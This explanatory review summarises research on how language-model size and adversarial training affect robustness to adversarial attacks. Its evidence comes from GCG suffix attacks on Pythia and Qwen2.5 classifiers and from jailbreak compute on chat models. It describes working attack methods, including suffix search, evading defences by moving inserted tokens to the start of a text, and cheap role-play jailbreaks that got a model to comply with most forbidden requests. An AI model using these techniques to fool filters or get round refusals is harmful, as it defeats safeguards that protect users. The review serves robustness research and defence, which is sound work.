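Most of the evidence comes from a project at the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Pythia suits the question because its models differ in little except size. A later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025), adds Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

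Each model made three passes over 20,000 labelled examples. There were six two-class tasks:

| Task | What the classifier decides | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 10 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 2 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 2 |
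| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 2 |

The last column shows how many steps the gradient-guided suffix attack, GCG, ran in the comparison of model sizes. Each step tests 128 candidate suffixes. Howe and colleagues chose a different number of steps for each task because a longer search fooled nearly every model almost every time, which would have hidden any effect of size. Success rates can therefore be compared between sizes on the same task, but not between tasks. The random-suffix attack had 1,280 tries on every task, equal to the number of candidates GCG tests in ten steps.

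The suffixes don't always look random. For example, GCG added ten tokens to an automatic notice about a failed download, including "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological", which are common in spam. A person would still recognise the notice as genuine.

### Size without a defence

On IMDB, the GCG attack's median success rate over five training runs fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia classifier to below 20% against the largest. Differences in accuracy on unmodified reviews can't explain this drop. In the project's first version, that accuracy was 87.5% for the smallest classifier and 98% for the largest. If the later classifiers were about as accurate, accuracy under attack rose from nearly zero to at least 78%.

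Results on the other tasks are less clear. On Spam, attacks succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Results for the random-suffix attack were similarly uneven. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust on most tasks, but that developers can't rely on size to make a model robust.

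Chance differences between models are large enough to hide the effect of size. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the first version of the project by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, repeated the fine-tuning with other random heads and with slightly earlier checkpoints of the pre-trained model. Both changes shifted robustness considerably, and the choice of checkpoint mattered more than the head. The variation was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. Comparing one small and one large classifier, each trained once, therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

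This test shows that two nearly identical pre-trained models can produce classifiers of quite different robustness. It doesn't show how the amount of pre-training affects robustness, because all the copies came from the last 10% of pre-training. To measure that, researchers would also have to fine-tune copies from much earlier.

The first version found little or no benefit from size without a defence, while the later one found a modest benefit on most tasks. The later version used three passes over the training data instead of one, and added two tasks and two more training runs per model. The papers don't show which of these changes led to the different result.

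### What more attack compute buys

A fixed number of attack steps takes more computation against a larger model, because every run of the model costs more. Howe and colleagues therefore divide the cost of an attack by the cost of pre-training its target. They estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass. Pre-training needs both for each of Pythia's 300 billion tokens:

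pre-training cost ≈ 6N × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10¹² × N

One GCG step on a text of L tokens needs a forward and a backward pass for the gradient and 128 forward passes for the candidates, or roughly 262 × N × L operations. As a share of pre-training, that is

262 × L / (1.8 × 10¹²)

Because N cancels out, a given number of attack steps uses the same share of pre-training compute at every Pythia size. For a 500-token text, one step uses about 0.000007% of that compute and 128 steps use about 0.0009%. If attacking a larger model takes a larger share, the model is harder to attack for reasons beyond the extra compute needed to run it. Using the share also makes economic sense because a larger model is more valuable to both the attacker and the owner, so both may be willing to spend more on it.

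The shares are less certain for Qwen2.5, because Alibaba hasn't published how many tokens it trained each size on. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. If the estimates are wrong, the smallest model will seem easier or harder to attack, relative to the others, than it is.

Success grew smoothly with attack compute at every size, a much cleaner pattern than the one for size alone. Let ρ be the success rate and κ the compute. Howe and colleagues plot the logarithm of the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), against the logarithm of κ, and describe the result by a straight line:

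log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a × log₁₀ κ + b

The slope a measures how much an attacker gains by using more compute. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the compute raises the success rate to 18% (odds of 2 to 9) if the slope is 1, but only to about 14% if the slope is 0.5. On the odds scale, differences between models remain visible even when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

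On Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, GCG needed a larger share of pre-training compute to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia models, and each further doubling of attack compute gained less. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, GCG's gain from each doubling changed little with model size. With random suffixes, the gain from each doubling fell with model size on PasswordMatch but rose on WordLength.

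Larger models have a clearer advantage when the attacker's effort varies than when it is fixed, but the advantage is still limited. Without adversarial training, even the largest models were fooled most of the time if the search ran long enough.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues next trained eight of the Pythia classifiers, up to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist GCG. They started from the ordinary fine-tuned classifiers and repeated the following steps:

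1. Attack 200 training texts and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the 20,000 clean texts. The number of attacked examples rises from 200 in the first round to 800 from the fourth round on.
3. Train the classifier on these 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.

Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, the program is more likely to select recent texts and those with a high loss. The attack also becomes stronger during training, from 8 GCG steps to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops fooling the improved classifier.

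On Spam, a 12-step attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the undefended models. After five rounds of adversarial training, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and 1% of the time or less against the three largest. In the 2025 version, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

Increasing size alone takes far more compute than adversarial training to get the same protection. On IMDB, where size helped most, extra pre-training cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%. Howe and colleagues report a 3,000% increase in pre-training compute, although their smallest and largest models differ by a factor of about 1,500. Adversarial training cut the success rate from 95% to 2% using less than 2% of the compute used for pre-training.

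Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each example took more compute to generate and train on. In an example from the paper's first version, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four. Training the smaller model took about 9% less compute, by the paper's count of weight updates. Generating its adversarial examples should also have taken less, since it went through twice as many rounds but was 2.5 times smaller. However, additional rounds brought diminishing returns, and with enough rounds the larger models ended up more robust.

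The later training schedule exaggerates how quickly large models learn. To keep total computation similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and spread the increase in attack strength over each model's full run. After five rounds, the smallest models had faced attacks of at most 13 steps, while the largest had faced attacks of 64. Some of the large models' advantage at that point may come from training against stronger attacks. This can't explain all of it, because in the first version every model faced the same ten-step attack throughout, and larger models still learned from fewer examples.

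Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the project's public data to estimate how the cost of the defence grows. He registered his analysis before looking at the results. For a Pythia classifier with N parameters, the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew in proportion to

N^0.60

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A classifier ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training, while its pre-training costs ten times as much. As a share of pre-training, the defence becomes about 60% cheaper.

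This is good news for a developer who needs a large model anyway, but choosing a larger model doesn't save compute on the defence, because the absolute amount still rises. The estimate also depends on the uneven training schedule, which could have pushed the exponent either way, since stronger attacks take more compute per round but may improve the classifier more. Canale's data come from classifiers trained and tested against GCG, so the exponent describes the compute needed to resist a known attack.

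### Attacks the training didn't include

A real attacker can search for longer than the developer did, or put the added tokens somewhere else. Howe and colleagues tested both.

Training against GCG with at most 64 steps also helped against GCG with 128 steps. All sizes improved at about the same rate. The larger Pythia models started out more robust than the smaller ones and stayed that way, while the Qwen2.5 models differed less by size. The training also helped against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack.

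The models faced a harder test when the attacker inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. Larger models still gained robustness as training went on, but some small ones stopped improving, and the smallest model on IMDB became easier to fool. The Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters resisted the moved tokens on Spam, but not on the harder Harmless task.

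The protection didn't carry over when the attacker put the tokens at the beginning of the text. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more useful representations for defending against different attacks, but the prefix result limits that explanation. Even the larger models seem to have learned mainly to discount odd tokens near the end of a text, which an attacker can get around by moving the tokens.

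The project's versions disagree about whether training on random suffixes protects against GCG:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GCG steps in the test | 10 | 128 |
| Result for larger models | Success below 25% after four rounds, for models above 100 million parameters | Success above 50% for nearly all models |
| Which sizes gained most | Larger | Smaller |

In the first version of their paper, Howe and colleagues thought that this kind of transfer might emerge once a model is large enough. The later results make that unlikely. Training on random suffixes apparently helped the larger models resist a short GCG search but not a long one, though the training also differed between the versions. They couldn't tell whether random suffixes are poor training because they are a different kind of attack or because they are a weak one.

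### When both sides spend more

Developers can do more adversarial training, and attackers can run longer searches. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues plot the compute used for adversarial training on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the compute needed to attack one text with a 5% chance of success in one version of the plot, and a 2% chance in the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the main plot shows both amounts as shares of pre-training compute.

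If the points for one model lie on a straight line with slope s, the cost of attack A depends on the cost of defence D as

A = k × Dˢ

where k is a constant for that model. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of an attack. With a slope below 1, it raises that cost by less than a factor of two.

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the attacker has just enough compute for a 2% success rate. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has twice as much but needs only 1.4 times as much to maintain that rate, so the success rate rises above 2%. After four doublings, the developer uses 16 times as much training compute, but the attacker needs only four times as much to maintain the 2% rate. The developer can still increase the compute an attack requires, but falls behind an attacker whose compute grows at the same rate.

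On IMDB, the slope was below 1 at every size. On Spam, it was close to 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones. The 2025 version, which covers more models and tasks, concludes that attacks improved relative to adversarial training for all of its models.

Yet Howe and colleagues think that size might eventually reverse the advantage. In their plot, the lines for larger models lie higher, which means that when defence uses the same share of pre-training compute, the attacker needs a larger share to attack a larger model. In the formula, k grows with model size.

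Suppose a developer switches to a model ten times larger and still spends 1% of pre-training compute on the defence, which therefore needs ten times as much compute. If the attack's share of pre-training compute also doubles, the attack needs 20 times as much. The attacker's compute has then grown faster than the developer's, even though extra training of either model would favour the attacker.

It is uncertain whether this continues at larger sizes. The lines cover models of up to a few billion parameters, and on Spam the slopes may fall as size increases, which would offset some of the gain. A better search algorithm could also make attacks easier at every size. The defender in this comparison also knows the type of attack in advance. An attacker who instead puts the tokens at the front of the text doesn't need the effort shown on the vertical axis.

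The slopes also don't show whether attackers or defenders use more compute today. By the estimate above, adversarial training with 0.5% of pre-training compute takes as much compute as about 540 attacks of 128 steps on a 500-token text. Someone who needs to get a single message past a filter uses far less compute than the filter's developer, but a spammer who needs a separate suffix for each of a million messages would use far more, unless one suffix works for many of them.

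### Other attacks and other kinds of model

The benefit of size may depend on the type of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce forbidden content. The compute that the GCG attack needed to succeed half the time rose 20-fold from the Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion. Most of that increase is because the larger model is about 15 times the size and takes more compute to run. For low-compute attacks that wrap the request in a ready-made disguise, such as a role-play, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold, and ten tries were still enough to get the largest model to comply with 94% of the requests.

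A chat model refusing a request is doing a different task from a classifier labelling a text. But if the same pattern holds for classifiers, making a spam filter larger would mainly protect it against attackers who run searches that need a lot of compute, and would help much less against simple tricks.

Larger size appears to help more dependably in image models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, across many kinds of image model. However, that average covers random disturbances, geometric masks, added objects and two standard sets of corrupted or restyled images. These mostly test robustness to noise and unfamiliar data, so the trend is weak evidence about how size affects robustness to GCG or TextFooler.

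The evidence on whether larger models better resist word substitutions is limited and inconsistent. In Turbal and colleagues' experiment, the larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 weren't consistently harder to fool than the smaller ones. Howe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zeyu Yang and others that also found size improved robustness unevenly under a substitution attack, but they point out that the attack's edits sometimes left the correct label unclear.

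Larger tests are lacking partly because they take so much compute. Raman and colleagues used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and each of their attacks still took about a day on one graphics processor, counting all the training runs. A substitution attack queries the model many times, and each query takes more compute as the model grows. Nobody has yet run TextFooler on all ten Pythia sizes, so the results on IMDB and Spam apply to attacks that add tokens and may not hold for attacks that change words.
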